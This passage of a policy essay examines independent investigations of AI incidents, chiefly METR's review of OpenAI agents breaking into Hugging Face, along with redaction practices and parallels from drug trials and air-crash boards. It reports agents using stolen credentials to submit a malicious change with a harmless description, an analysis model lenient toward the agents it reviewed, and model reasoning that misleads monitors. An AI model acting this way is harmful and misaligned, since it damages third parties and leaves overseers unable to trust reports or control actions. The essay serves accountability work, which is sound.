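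Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. If the average was two million tokens, or about 1.5 million words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 100 hours for each transcript. Reading all 1,300 would take 130,000 hours, which is more than two years of full-time work for a team of 30, and the public would have to wait that long for the findings.

A larger team would therefore still have needed AI, though it could have checked more of the AI's work. METR says a similar investigation without AI would have been completely infeasible in the time it had.

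### Relying on OpenAI's model and goodwill

The team did most of its analysis with GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also accounted for about 5 percent of the agents in the attack. OpenAI's internal research model accounted for the rest. Copies of Sol, which METR calls analysis agents, searched the transcripts, wrote summaries and picked out passages for people to read.

METR took no fee, but it estimates that it used about $400,000 worth of free model access from OpenAI. That is about $22,000 per person per day, or $300 per transcript. Free access gives investigators less reason to be lenient than a fee would, because they can't spend it on anything else. OpenAI's control over how much they could do with the model is a bigger concern.

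At first, OpenAI's cyber filters interfered with the work, just as other safeguards had blocked Hugging Face's responders. OpenAI then let the team use Sol without the filters, which METR calls crucial, and also supplied a version without guardrails for some of the analysis. It raised the team's rate limit from 40 million tokens a minute on the first visit to 180 million on the second and 400 million on the third.

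The speed limit made a big difference on such short visits. The team searched the full set of transcripts 12 times, each time for a different kind of behavior. If the transcripts averaged two million tokens, those searches would have taken 13 hours at the original limit and about 80 minutes at the final one. A developer could obstruct an investigation by leaving the ordinary speed limit in place.

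A fund financed by a levy on developers could pay for the model use, though at this price two or three investigations would use up $1 million. The developer would still have to lift the filters and speed limits, so the agreement should cover that no matter who pays.

### The errors and the leniency

The analysis agents made mistakes that the team did not notice for some time. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a draft chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. A search for agents that had considered alerting a human returned ten results, but only three to six were genuine. METR expects that other errors remain. The analysis agents also wrote well over a thousand pages, and the team didn't have time to read much of the output from three of its 12 searches.

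Sol was also too lenient, often adopting the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, an attacking agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to private Hugging Face code, with a harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent that wrote up the episode did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second analysis agent then suggested that the first might have overstated how serious the behavior was, since other attacking agents on the message board had approved it, but their approval does not excuse it.

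This leniency casts doubt on one of the report's more reassuring findings, that agents seldom seemed motivated to deceive humans, because that finding came mainly from searches by Sol. METR says it cannot rule out that Sol lied or gave a misleading picture, although it noticed no specific case.

The report's account of the agents' motives also needs caution. Sol labeled 97 of 100 agents as wanting information about the test's scoring program, but the team had no time to check the labels carefully. The size of the message board is better established, because the team could compare the messages with the transcripts.

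### Other ways to analyze the evidence

Readers of the report asked whether the team could have used a model from another company. A rival's model would have had no part in the attack, but the transcripts contained the private reasoning of an unreleased OpenAI model. OpenAI would have had good reason not to share that reasoning with Anthropic or Google. A rival company might also benefit from a harsh report, and its model's safeguards could block the work.

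Running an open-weight model on OpenAI's own machines would have kept the evidence inside the company. Hugging Face had used one successfully, but on a far smaller log. OpenAI's team had to search what may have been billions of tokens, much of it in shorthand the agents had invented. A less capable model would probably have made more mistakes than Sol did.

Anthropic used Claude to check for further break-ins by Claude, having it review 9.2 million transcripts that an automated scan had selected. Claude might be lenient when reviewing its own conduct. An unrelated model could be lenient too, because a model's written reasoning can persuade an automated monitor that nothing is wrong, as Anthropic found with Claude Mythos 5.

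A second model is therefore more useful as a check on the first than as a replacement for it. It could analyze a random tenth of the transcripts, and people could read the passages where the two models disagreed. This would expose many of the errors that only one model makes, at modest cost, but not the errors they share.

Human reading can be a more independent check. Three people could read 300 random excerpts of 5,000 words each in a little over three ten-hour days. If Sol had mislabeled 10 percent of them, its estimated overall error rate would be between roughly 7 and 13 percent. The readers would sometimes lack the context to understand an excerpt, a problem the OpenAI team often had.

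Random samples often miss rare behavior. If only three of the 1,300 transcripts contained serious deception, a sample of 60 complete transcripts would have a 13 percent chance of including any of them. To estimate how much rare misconduct the model misses, investigators could add invented cases to copies of real transcripts and count how many the model flags. If it flags 18 of 20, it probably misses about one in ten cases of that kind. This works only for misconduct that the investigators can imagine.

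### The model that the team could not question

METR could not run any experiments on the internal research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. This was an understandable precaution with a model that had just broken into another company, but it prevented some of the most informative tests.

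Similar experiments on Mythos 5 had helped persuade Anthropic to withdraw its first diagnosis. Anthropic concluded that Claude's statements alone did not justify such strong claims about what Claude believed. METR's account of why the agents attacked Hugging Face also depends heavily on what the agents wrote at the time, and METR could not test that account with the main model.

If OpenAI still has the encrypted copy, it could run the model on machines with no network connection and let investigators submit tests under supervision. Some critics suspected that OpenAI had restricted the model mainly to protect research secrets. Supervised testing would also largely address any concern about protecting secrets, since investigators would see the model's output but could not copy the model.

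### Whether the investigation was independent

Some critics said that the investigation should not be called independent. OpenAI had invited the investigators, set the dates, agreed on the questions, supplied the tools and kept a right to redact the report, and it then got public credit for accepting outside scrutiny. Others objected to using a model that had taken part in the attack to analyze the evidence, a method that would fail badly if models ever colluded in earnest. More sympathetic readers pointed out that OpenAI had let the team return twice, and that the team's report was much better than having only OpenAI's account.

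METR and Redwood called OpenAI's cooperation an excellent precedent and thought it very valuable to bring in outsiders early, while the company was still working out what had happened. The investigation supports their view on early involvement. The team's questions led OpenAI to test its own selection of transcripts, and OpenAI discovered that the selection covered less than a third of the relevant activity. OpenAI's report also drew partly on the team's work. An investigator who arrived months later might have had more freedom, but could also have found that staff had moved on or the company had deleted logs.

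Other developers should copy OpenAI's willingness to answer questions and fill gaps, but not the original terms. OpenAI could have refused each of the later improvements, and the team would then have had to publish a much weaker report or none.

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, September 2026) argues that outside investigations should work more like science than like the verification of a company's claims. Investigators would form hypotheses, look for ways to test them, and publish as much of the evidence as they could. Outsiders could then judge the conclusions for themselves, and a company would find it harder to get away with hiring a friendly evaluator. A fixed list of questions suits this approach poorly, because after a surprising result investigators may need to ask something that nobody thought to include.

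Cotra acknowledges that the Hugging Face report describes its methods but does not include the prompts or code. The team found that changing the prompts reduced some of Sol's errors, so without them outsiders can't tell how much of the leniency came from the model and how much from its instructions. An investigator could avoid this by getting permission, before starting work, to publish the prompts.

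### The terms Anthropic accepted

METR's next incident agreement was considerably better. On September 9 Anthropic announced that METR would investigate the four break-ins by Claude models.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Material at the center of the case | About 1,300 transcripts | Seven test runs |
| Time | Two days planned, six in the end | Eight weeks, with extensions if both sides agree |
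| Records | Sets that OpenAI assembled for fixed dates | Wide-ranging access, including transcripts from outside the dates of the incidents |
| Staff | In-depth conversations with nine researchers | Employees may share confidential information |
| Raw evidence available to the public | Excerpts in METR's report | The complete Mythos 5 transcript |
| METR's report | August 26, 2026 | None by early December 2026 |

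The model worked for between 10 and 34 hours in each of the seven runs, so people could realistically read all the central evidence. Even if each transcript had two million tokens, three people could read all seven in about six weeks. METR could then reach its own view of the models' conduct without relying on an AI summary.

METR would still need AI to check whether Anthropic had missed any incidents. The company's first scan selected less than 2 percent of its 481 million transcripts for Claude to review. The scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, so Claude would not have reviewed a run that left no such signs. METR could look for missed incidents by sampling the transcripts that the scan did not select. This would be a good use of METR's time, because an earlier search had already missed the fourth incident.

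The agreement's main weakness is that METR needs Anthropic's consent to extend it. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary, but an intention is weaker than a contractual right. If the eight weeks began on the day of the announcement, they ended on November 4. The report's absence could be due to an extension, a careful review or competing work at METR, so the delay is not evidence of obstruction. A fixed date for an interim report would at least have let the public know where the investigation stood.

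METR's other work at Anthropic shows how much the terms can vary between the same two organizations. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on a single company document. They began before Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. That team can use roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Сизов (2026) in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*.

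Searching a company's records is much better than requesting them, because investigators can't request a record they don't know about. At OpenAI, the team had no direct access to the company's systems. But good access doesn't guarantee an informative report. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

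### A checklist of terms to secure

An investigator has the most bargaining power before it agrees to take part, since the developer wants to announce an outside investigation. If the developer won't accept every term, the investigator should insist on a completeness test and the right to publish the terms, because these let readers judge how the other limits affected the findings.

- **Questions:** The investigator writes the list and can add to it. The developer can suggest questions, and the report names any that it refused.
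- **Dates:** The period expands to include related events. The investigator can always look outside it to test the evidence.
- **Preservation:** The developer immediately suspends routine deletion of logs and keeps a secure copy of every model involved.
- **Records:** The investigator can search the relevant systems directly, with help from staff. If that is impossible, the developer provides a list of all the records it holds.
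- **Completeness:** Both sides agree on a random test and a minimum result, such as 90 percent coverage. If the evidence falls short, the developer supplies more.
- **Staff:** The investigator chooses whom to interview, including security staff and anyone who raised an early warning. Employees can share confidential information without a manager present.
- **Model access:** The investigator can run supervised experiments on the models involved, on isolated machines if necessary.
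- **Analysis tools:** The developer lifts filters and speed limits before the first day. It fixes the amount of free use in advance and allows a second model on its premises.
- **Human checks:** The schedule includes time for people to read random samples and to test the analysis model with planted cases. The investigator can publish its prompts.
- **Time:** The investigator can extend the work by a set period without the developer's consent, and keeps access to the evidence until publication.
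- **Terms:** The investigator can publish the whole agreement, including the value of any free support and every later change.

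## Reviewing, redacting and publishing the findings

The developer usually reads the investigators' report before the public does. Depending on the agreement, the developer can comment, correct facts, remove passages, choose the publication date or block publication. Developers have good reasons to want some of these powers, because investigators who have spent weeks in a company's records learn things that could help a competitor or a thief. But a developer can also use any of them to avoid embarrassment.

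### What each power protects and what it can hide

| Power | What it protects | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Comment on the draft | Fairness, and the investigator's grasp of the system | Criticism that the investigator then softens |
| Correct facts | Accuracy | A disputed interpretation that the developer calls an error |
| Redact passages | Trade secrets, unrepaired flaws, the privacy of victims and staff | Evidence that readers need to check a conclusion |
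| Veto the report | Secrets that a reader could work out from the report as a whole | Every finding, and perhaps the fact that anyone investigated |
| Choose the date | Time to repair flaws and warn victims | Bad news until after a product launch or a vote on new laws |

Readers have the most trouble detecting the effect of a developer's comments, because a sentence softened at the developer's request looks like any other, whereas a black bar shows that something is missing. OpenAI's feedback on the draft about the Hugging Face attack went beyond redactions, and in response METR corrected errors and edited the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. Many of these changes were probably improvements, but METR's worry about future invitations gives readers reason to wonder how the earlier draft read.

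One remedy is to publish both drafts. After reviewing part of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) published its original review in May alongside an updated one, with an appendix explaining the differences. In both, METR found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim of very low risk from models automating research, so readers could see that the main criticism remained. This won't always be possible, because a first draft may contain secrets or a false accusation.

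### How the terms differed in 2026

METR had the most freedom under the terms for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, its May study of four developers. When it published the findings, METR explained that each company received a private report and approved which of its non-public evidence could appear, but had no editorial control. METR sent the companies the draft a week early as notice and did not ask for their approval. But a company could withdraw without public disclosure, so readers can't rule out that another developer took part and then left.

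Anthropic had broader powers over two reports published on November 5. One assessed how much AI was speeding up the company's research, and the other was METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

| METR report (2026) | The developer's power | What it removed |
|---|---|---|
| Risks at four companies, May | Approve the use of its own non-public evidence | Nothing important beyond what METR noted |
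| Hugging Face attack, August | Redact anything non-public except the general scope and terms | Most direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, and some figures |
| One section of an Anthropic risk report, October | Veto the review | Nothing |
| Speed of AI research at Anthropic, November | Redact anything non-public | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |
| Automated-research section of Anthropic's August risk report, November | Redact anything non-public | METR describes every removal that mattered to its conclusions |

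OpenAI's redactions in August did fairly little damage. METR's private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 excerpts from the agents' written reasoning, and OpenAI allowed thirty in the public version, citing intellectual property. METR paraphrased others and marked each paraphrase with curly braces. A competitor could train a model on long stretches of such reasoning, but it would learn little from another seventy short excerpts. Readers lost some of the evidence for METR's account of the agents' motives, which depends on what the agents wrote. Still, METR states at the top of the report that OpenAI redacted nothing else important to the report's conclusions.

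A list of redactions can't show all of a developer's influence on a report. Anthropic held a veto over the October review by METR's Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, and removed nothing. The review may have needed no changes, but an investigator who wants a report published also has to guess what the developer will accept. If Anthropic had used the veto, the public might never have heard of the review.

Later that month, in its update on independent evaluators, Anthropic promised that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. The company argued that it could not make everything public itself because some information would help malicious users and some, such as details of its computing power and training, was commercially sensitive. Evaluators would examine this information and give the public evidence and reasoned conclusions. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*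 (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions under the new arrangement, but EconoTimes reported that it can still require METR to redact some sensitive findings.

### What Anthropic removed in November

The November assessment showed how much difference that power makes. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes a team equivalent to two and a half full-time people that worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and interviewed about fifteen employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

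The main public evidence is an index of benchmark scores, on which Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other ways of analyzing the scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. Someone who saw only these numbers could reasonably believe the acceleration was modest. METR also saw internal data on training and computing power, forecasts for a future model, and the company's own analyses of how much AI was helping. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow the acceleration.

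METR's agreement at least let it disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the missing material. METR did so at the top of the report and included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Without this warning, readers would probably have assumed that the benchmark index was METR's best evidence. But METR found some redactions hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect. It also noted that much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations. That makes the redactions a bigger problem, because other experts might have interpreted the evidence differently.

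Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." This is a serious reason, since details of how one company speeds up its research could help others do the same, and Anthropic's chief executive had called on the industry in September to slow down. The same details are also valuable trade secrets. When a redaction protects both public safety and a company's lead, outsiders can't tell which mattered more to the company. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them if the report couldn't have been released otherwise.

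Careful wording can also mislead readers, even where no redaction is marked. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the overall speedup could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one leading indicator implied 1.97 and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate, but it left out how close that estimate was to two and how uncertain the company was. METR could point this out only because it had both versions.

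The difference mattered because Anthropic uses thresholds to decide when a model needs further precautions. In its review of the risk report, METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### The UK Parliament asks for the full text

On November 18 the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), its report on AI safety. The report lists gaps in British regulation, including the lack of legal powers to access models and the lack of independent checks on safety claims. Nine days later the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, asked Anthropic for the full version of METR's November assessment.

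Anthropic refused on December 4. White, who heads the company's business in the UK and Ireland, wrote that the missing information was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers (White, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). White accepted that the refusal "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess. Byrne, the chair, replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by December 11 and arguing that a good reason not to publish something is not a reason to keep it from a parliamentary committee (Byrne, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*).

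Byrne is right that Anthropic's stated reason doesn't apply well to a confidential copy for the committee, which doesn't build AI models. Anthropic could reasonably worry about leaks, though. The committee has 11 members, and British law protects MPs from lawsuits over what they say in parliamentary proceedings, so Anthropic would have no legal remedy if one revealed a secret in a debate. Anthropic could let a few members and technical advisers read the report in a supervised room without keeping copies. It could also let the UK's AI Security Institute, which already works with the company on the security of its models, read the report and tell the committee whether the missing evidence supports METR's conclusions.

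Select committees can demand papers, but the House of Commons has little practical power to punish a company that refuses, especially a foreign one. The US Congress can enforce a subpoena more easily against an American company. Mowshowitz urges Congress to do so, following a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper.

### What happens when a drug's sponsor controls the results

Drug companies sponsor most trials of their own products, which has long given them similar control over what doctors learn. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) is a review of 75 papers on the effects of this sponsorship, published by Cochrane, a network that reviews medical evidence. It found that industry-sponsored studies reported favorable results 27 percent more often than other studies, and favorable conclusions 34 percent more often. If 50 of every 100 independent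 studies reported favorable results, about 64 of every 100 sponsored ones would.

The sponsored studies did about as well as the others on standard measures of quality and better on blinding, which keeps patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment. But their conclusions agreed with their results less often. That is consistent with sponsors influencing how authors describe the findings, which a check of the methods alone could miss.

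The review can't prove that sponsorship caused the difference. Companies may choose to test drugs that they already expect to work, which would make their results more favorable even if the studies were run honestly. The data on harms, which are closer to what an incident report covers, were too sparse to show whether sponsored studies differed.

Merck's trial of rofecoxib, a painkiller it sold as Vioxx from 1999, is a well-documented case of findings being left out of a published paper. The trial, called VIGOR, compared Vioxx with an older drug, naproxen, in 8,076 patients. The paper, published in November 2000, reported 17 heart attacks among patients on Vioxx and 4 among those on naproxen, but omitted three more in the Vioxx group. In 2005 the editors of the *New England Journal of Medicine* published a statement of concern after learning that at least two authors had known about the three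 cases more than four months before publication. The authors replied that the cases came after the planned cutoff for heart data, which was a month earlier than the cutoff for stomach problems.

The three missing cases attracted most of the attention, but the published paper already showed about four times as many heart attacks on Vioxx as on naproxen. Merck's explanation, that naproxen protected the heart, was possible at the time, and testing it required trials that compared Vioxx with a placebo. *Pooled Analysis of Rofecoxib Placebo-Controlled Clinical Trial Data* (Ross, Madigan and colleagues, 2009) combined those trials and found that by June 2001 the data pointed to a 35 percent higher risk of death or serious cardiovascular events such as heart attacks, a result of borderline statistical significance. Merck withdrew Vioxx more than three years after that date, in September 2004, when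 another trial clearly showed the danger.

A regulator's access to data didn't solve everything either. The FDA had learned of the three heart attacks before the VIGOR paper appeared, and Merck added a warning about heart risks to the drug's label in April 2002. Psaty and Kronmal (2008) describe a more troubling episode in *Reporting Mortality Findings in Trials of Rofecoxib for Alzheimer Disease or Cognitive Impairment*. In April 2001, Merck counted 34 deaths on Vioxx and 12 on placebo in an internal analysis of two trials. In July it sent the FDA a different analysis, mostly limited to the time patients spent on the drug, with 29 deaths on Vioxx and 17 on placebo. Merck has denied misleading the agency. Researchers on both studies had worked for people suing the company, but they used Merck's records.

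### What registration, monitoring boards and data access fixed

Medicine introduced or strengthened several protections after cases like this.

| Protection | What it fixed | What remained | Equivalent for an AI incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public registration before a trial starts | Sponsors could no longer easily bury a trial or change its main question unnoticed | Many results appear late or never | A public list of investigations, with their questions and due dates |
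| Independent monitoring board | Outsiders see the results during the trial and can advise stopping it | Members may have ties to the sponsor | An outsider who reads early findings and can warn the public |
| Regulator's access to full data | Specialists can redo the sponsor's analysis | Doctors and patients may not hear what the regulator knows | The report without redactions, together with the logs |

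The US government opened its public clinical trial registry in 2000. From 2005 leading medical journals refused to publish most new trials whose sponsors had not registered them at the start, and a 2007 law required many sponsors to post results. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) found that 17 of 30 large heart trials funded by the US government and published before 2000 showed a significant benefit on their main measure, compared with 2 of 25 published afterwards. Registration makes it harder to present a chance result on a secondary measure as the one the researchers had been looking for. But better existing treatments may also have made new benefits harder to find.

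Many clinical trial sponsors ignored the duty to post results until someone began tracking compliance. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) reported in *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* that only 41 percent of trials met the one-year deadline. Companies did better than universities and hospitals, so commercial interest can't explain all the missing results. A register of AI investigations could be much smaller and easier to check than a trial register. With one, the public would have known in July 2026, a month before METR's report, which questions OpenAI had agreed to let METR examine. A register would also prevent a developer from quietly leaving an investigation that was going badly.

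The board monitoring the trial that led to Vioxx's withdrawal saw the extra heart attacks and strokes and recommended stopping. The board for VIGOR, another Vioxx trial, had also seen more cardiovascular events on the drug but let the trial continue. Krumholz, Ross and colleagues (2007) report in *What have we learnt from Vioxx?* that the head of VIGOR's board received a consulting contract from Merck two weeks before the trial ended and had disclosed family ownership of Merck stock. These ties show that outside monitors need independence rules too, though they don't prove that the board decided wrongly.

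Regulators can see what is missing from the public record. In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Turner and colleagues (2008) compared FDA files on 74 trials with what appeared in medical journals. The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, or about half. In the journals, 94 percent of the published trials appeared positive, because researchers had left 22 of the less favorable ones unpublished and presented 11 others as successes. A doctor who read the journals would have had a much better opinion of the drugs than the FDA's reviewers, who had the full record.

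### Redactions by category

An investigator could require the developer to give a reason for every redaction. When US agencies release records under the Freedom of Information Act, they must mark how much they removed and which legal exemption they relied on. An AI report could sort redactions into four categories, each specifying when the removed text would be restored.

| Category | What the developer may remove | When it should reappear |
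|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets | Training methods, computing power, long stretches of a model's reasoning | After a year, unless the developer gives a current reason to renew |
| Security | Working passwords, unrepaired flaws, usable exploit code | After the repair, except for code that is still dangerous |
| Third parties | A victim's private files, the names of junior staff | When the victim or employee agrees |
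| Legal secrecy | Material that a court or agency has ordered the developer to withhold | When the order ends |

The list deliberately has no category for embarrassment or legal liability. A developer that wanted to hide an ignored warning would have to claim it was a trade secret, and someone could later show that the claim was false. But "trade secret" can cover almost anything about a model. A detailed label can also reveal the secret, as METR's difficulty in describing some of Anthropic's redactions shows. In those cases, the investigator could state only the category, the length of the redacted passage and whether a conclusion depends on it.

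### A second reader for redactions

Someone other than the developer should check whether the labels are accurate. The European Medicines Agency, which evaluates drugs for the European Union, began publishing companies' clinical reports in 2016. Companies proposed commercial redactions and justified each one, but the agency decided which to accept. It rejected most of the proposals in the first year, and only about 0.01 percent of the 1.3 million pages it published contained a commercial redaction. Drug companies continued to seek approval in Europe, although they had little choice if they wanted to sell there. The work required a lot of staff, and the agency suspended most of it for several years after Brexit forced it to move from London to Amsterdam.

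METR has already done part of this job for Anthropic's reports. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on both redacted and unredacted drafts, and its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covered the redactions Anthropic had made for the public version. But the scope of such a review can be too narrow. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* did not assess whether Anthropic had been right to leave out non-public evidence.

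An investigator can't be the only judge of redactions to its own report, particularly if it hopes the developer will invite it back. A separate reviewer, perhaps a retired judge working with an engineer, could compare the redacted and unredacted versions in about a week and assess whether each removed passage fits its category and whether the remaining text would mislead a careful reader. The second question would cover wording like Anthropic's "factor of 2" as well as blacked-out text. The published report would include the reviewer's signed answers. Developers would have to trust one or two more people with their secrets, but that risk is small compared with publication, and they could host the review on their own premises.

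The second reader could still be wrong, and could make the developer restore a passage only if the original agreement allowed it. But a public statement that the developer had hidden something without a good reason would be embarrassing enough to discourage many unnecessary redactions.

### An unredacted copy for a regulator

A regulator that received the whole report could act on evidence the public can't see, for instance by making a developer repair a safeguard before the next test. It could also compare cases from several developers. This remedy suits the material Anthropic removed in November, which might be dangerous to share with a competitor but not with a competent agency.

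The Vioxx case suggests that the regulator should get the logs and methods as well as the report, have staff who can rerun the analysis, and be able to tell the public that a published conclusion is misleading, even if it can't fully explain why. It needs the logs and methods because a company can choose an analysis that makes the result look milder. A government that holds many such reports becomes a target for spies, so it might inspect the most sensitive records at the developer's offices instead of storing them.

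### A fixed publication date

None of these protections works if the developer can postpone the report indefinitely. The agreement should set a publication date before the investigation starts, just as security researchers give software makers a deadline to fix a flaw. The developer would usually need no more than thirty days after receiving the draft to comment and propose redactions. METR's four-company report shows that a week can be enough when the developers have already approved the evidence.

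If the two sides still disagreed about a passage on the publication date, the investigator would publish the report with that passage redacted and marked as disputed, and the second reader could settle the dispute afterwards. The developer would gain nothing by delaying, and its secrets would stay protected in the meantime. Without a fixed date, the investigator may give up a justified finding to get the rest of the report published.

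A fixed date could force investigators to publish before they understand what happened, a real danger in a case as large as the Hugging Face attack. They could instead publish an interim report that describes the events they have established, lists the open questions and sets a new date for the rest. The developer could get an extension for an unrepaired flaw that attackers might use, but only for the passages that describe it.

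## When a public body should choose the investigator

Fixed publication dates and limits on redaction work only if the developer has agreed to them. A public body with legal powers could impose them without the developer's agreement, and could also choose the investigator. Governments have long handled air crashes this way, and the US tried a weaker version for cyberattacks from 2022 to 2025. In December 2026 the US had no comparable body for AI incidents, although several members of Congress wanted to create one.

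### What the law would have to settle

A law would have to define which incidents the body must investigate, because a body that picks its own cases can avoid one that embarrasses the government or a powerful company. Unauthorized entry into someone else's system is a good test for reporting an incident, but investigating every such entry could require more staff than anyone could provide. The law could require an investigation only if a model also hurt someone, entered several organizations' systems, or went unnoticed by its developer for more than a week. The Medicare and wiki cases would both have qualified, though neither caused any known injury.

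Near misses should count too. In July 2017 an Air Canada jet landing at San Francisco lined up with a taxiway where four airliners were waiting, and pulled up about 60 feet above the ground. Nobody was hurt, but the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, treated it as a serious case. By the time the board heard about it, the airline had flown the plane again and new sound had overwritten the cockpit recording. A duty to preserve evidence therefore has to start when the event happens, before any investigator asks. An AI developer would have to keep the logs, the agents' messages and a working copy of each model.

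The body would also need the power to compel experiments. The Decoder reports that METR thinks a full investigation needs to include running the models, searching the training data for similar behavior, and retraining a model without some of that data to see what changes. A subpoena can force a company to hand over documents or send a witness, but it doesn't normally force it to run a new test. OpenAI kept its research model encrypted throughout METR's investigation, and a law limited to subpoenas might not have changed that.

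The public body, rather than the company, would decide what to publish. The NTSB's governing law protects trade secrets but lets the board release them when health or safety requires it, after giving the company a chance to object.

The last question is whether investigators should also assign blame. The NTSB doesn't, and US law bars anyone from using its conclusions as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, although claimants can use the facts its staff collect. People are more willing to explain a mistake to someone who isn't building a case against them. Police and regulators can still run their own inquiries.

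This arrangement can look too kind to the company. *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley asked OpenAI's chief executive in September, "Who is held liable when AI goes rogue?" For now, though, prosecutors would have little basis for charges. *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026) explains that the main US hacking law requires specific intent, and in many of these cases nobody had asked the agent to break into anything. Hawley has suggested changing that law to make developers criminally liable for their agents' hacks. If Congress did so, it would also have to protect what engineers tell a safety investigator, because otherwise they would have good reason to refuse interviews.

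### How manufacturers take part in air crash investigations

The NTSB has about 400 staff, far too few to know every aircraft in detail. It therefore invites organizations involved in an accident to join the investigation as "parties". After an airline crash, the parties usually include the airline, the makers of the aircraft and its engines, and the pilots' union. The Federal Aviation Administration, the industry's regulator, takes part by law.

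An NTSB employee leads the investigation and divides it into groups, such as one for the engines and one for the flight recorders. The parties' specialists examine the evidence alongside NTSB staff and check their group's factual notes. Parties can't send lawyers or insurers. Once the factual record is complete, each party may submit its own proposed conclusions. NTSB staff then write the analysis without the parties, and the board members vote on the cause.

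Parties also can't release information about the investigation without permission. In 2018 the board removed Tesla from an inquiry into a fatal crash involving its driver-assistance system, after the company published its own account. Tesla said it had already withdrawn. In 2024 Boeing gave reporters unreleased details about a panel that had blown off a 737 in flight. The board stopped sharing information with Boeing and barred it from questioning other participants at the hearing. Under similar rules, OpenAI could have announced in July that its models had attacked Hugging Face, but it couldn't have given its own explanation for the attack during the investigation.

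Parties to an investigation often have opposing interests, which helps the investigators. An airline would rather blame a faulty part, while the manufacturer would rather blame the pilot. METR didn't have this advantage at OpenAI because it dealt with only one company. A public investigation of the July attack could have included Hugging Face and the institutions that built ExploitGym as parties, and each would have had reason to challenge OpenAI's account.

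The policy research organization RAND studied the party system at the NTSB's request and criticized it in *Safety in the Skies* (2000). The companies most likely to become parties are also the most likely to be sued afterward. Their engineers can steer a group toward a theory that suits their employer, and they learn what the investigators know long before the victims' families do. RAND recommended that the board make more use of independent experts from universities and government laboratories, especially in complicated cases.

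Two crashes in the 1990s illustrate RAND's concern. A USAir Boeing 737 crashed near Pittsburgh in 1994, killing 132 people. Boeing argued that the pilot had probably pushed the wrong rudder pedal. After four and a half years, the NTSB concluded that a valve had most likely jammed and moved the rudder opposite to the pilot's command. In 1996, a TWA Boeing 747 exploded off New York, killing 230 people. Boeing didn't give investigators a 1980 study of heat around the fuel tanks of a military 747 until 1999, and even a subpoena is little use for getting a record that investigators don't know exists.

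RAND's remedy would be harder to apply to AI. Many universities have wind tunnels and hydraulics experts, but few have trained a model similar to those in the July attack. Former employees of other developers could provide some of the missing expertise.

The NTSB also can't make anyone carry out its recommendations. In July 2026 its chair, Jennifer Homendy, urged Congress to end a months-long standoff over competing aviation safety measures (Shepardson, 2026, *NTSB chair urges Congress to pass aviation safety legislation*). An AI board would need a regulator willing to act on its reports.

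### What the Cyber Safety Review Board did without subpoenas

The US had a board to review major cyberattacks, the Cyber Safety Review Board. President Biden ordered its creation in 2021, and it began work the next year inside the Department of Homeland Security. It combined senior officials with part-time members from industry, who contributed knowledge that the government lacked but often worked for companies with a stake in the outcome.

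Its best-known report, published in April 2024, examined how hackers linked to China had broken into Microsoft's email service the year before. The hackers read the mail of 22 organizations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. The board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the attack and that its security culture was inadequate and needed an overhaul.

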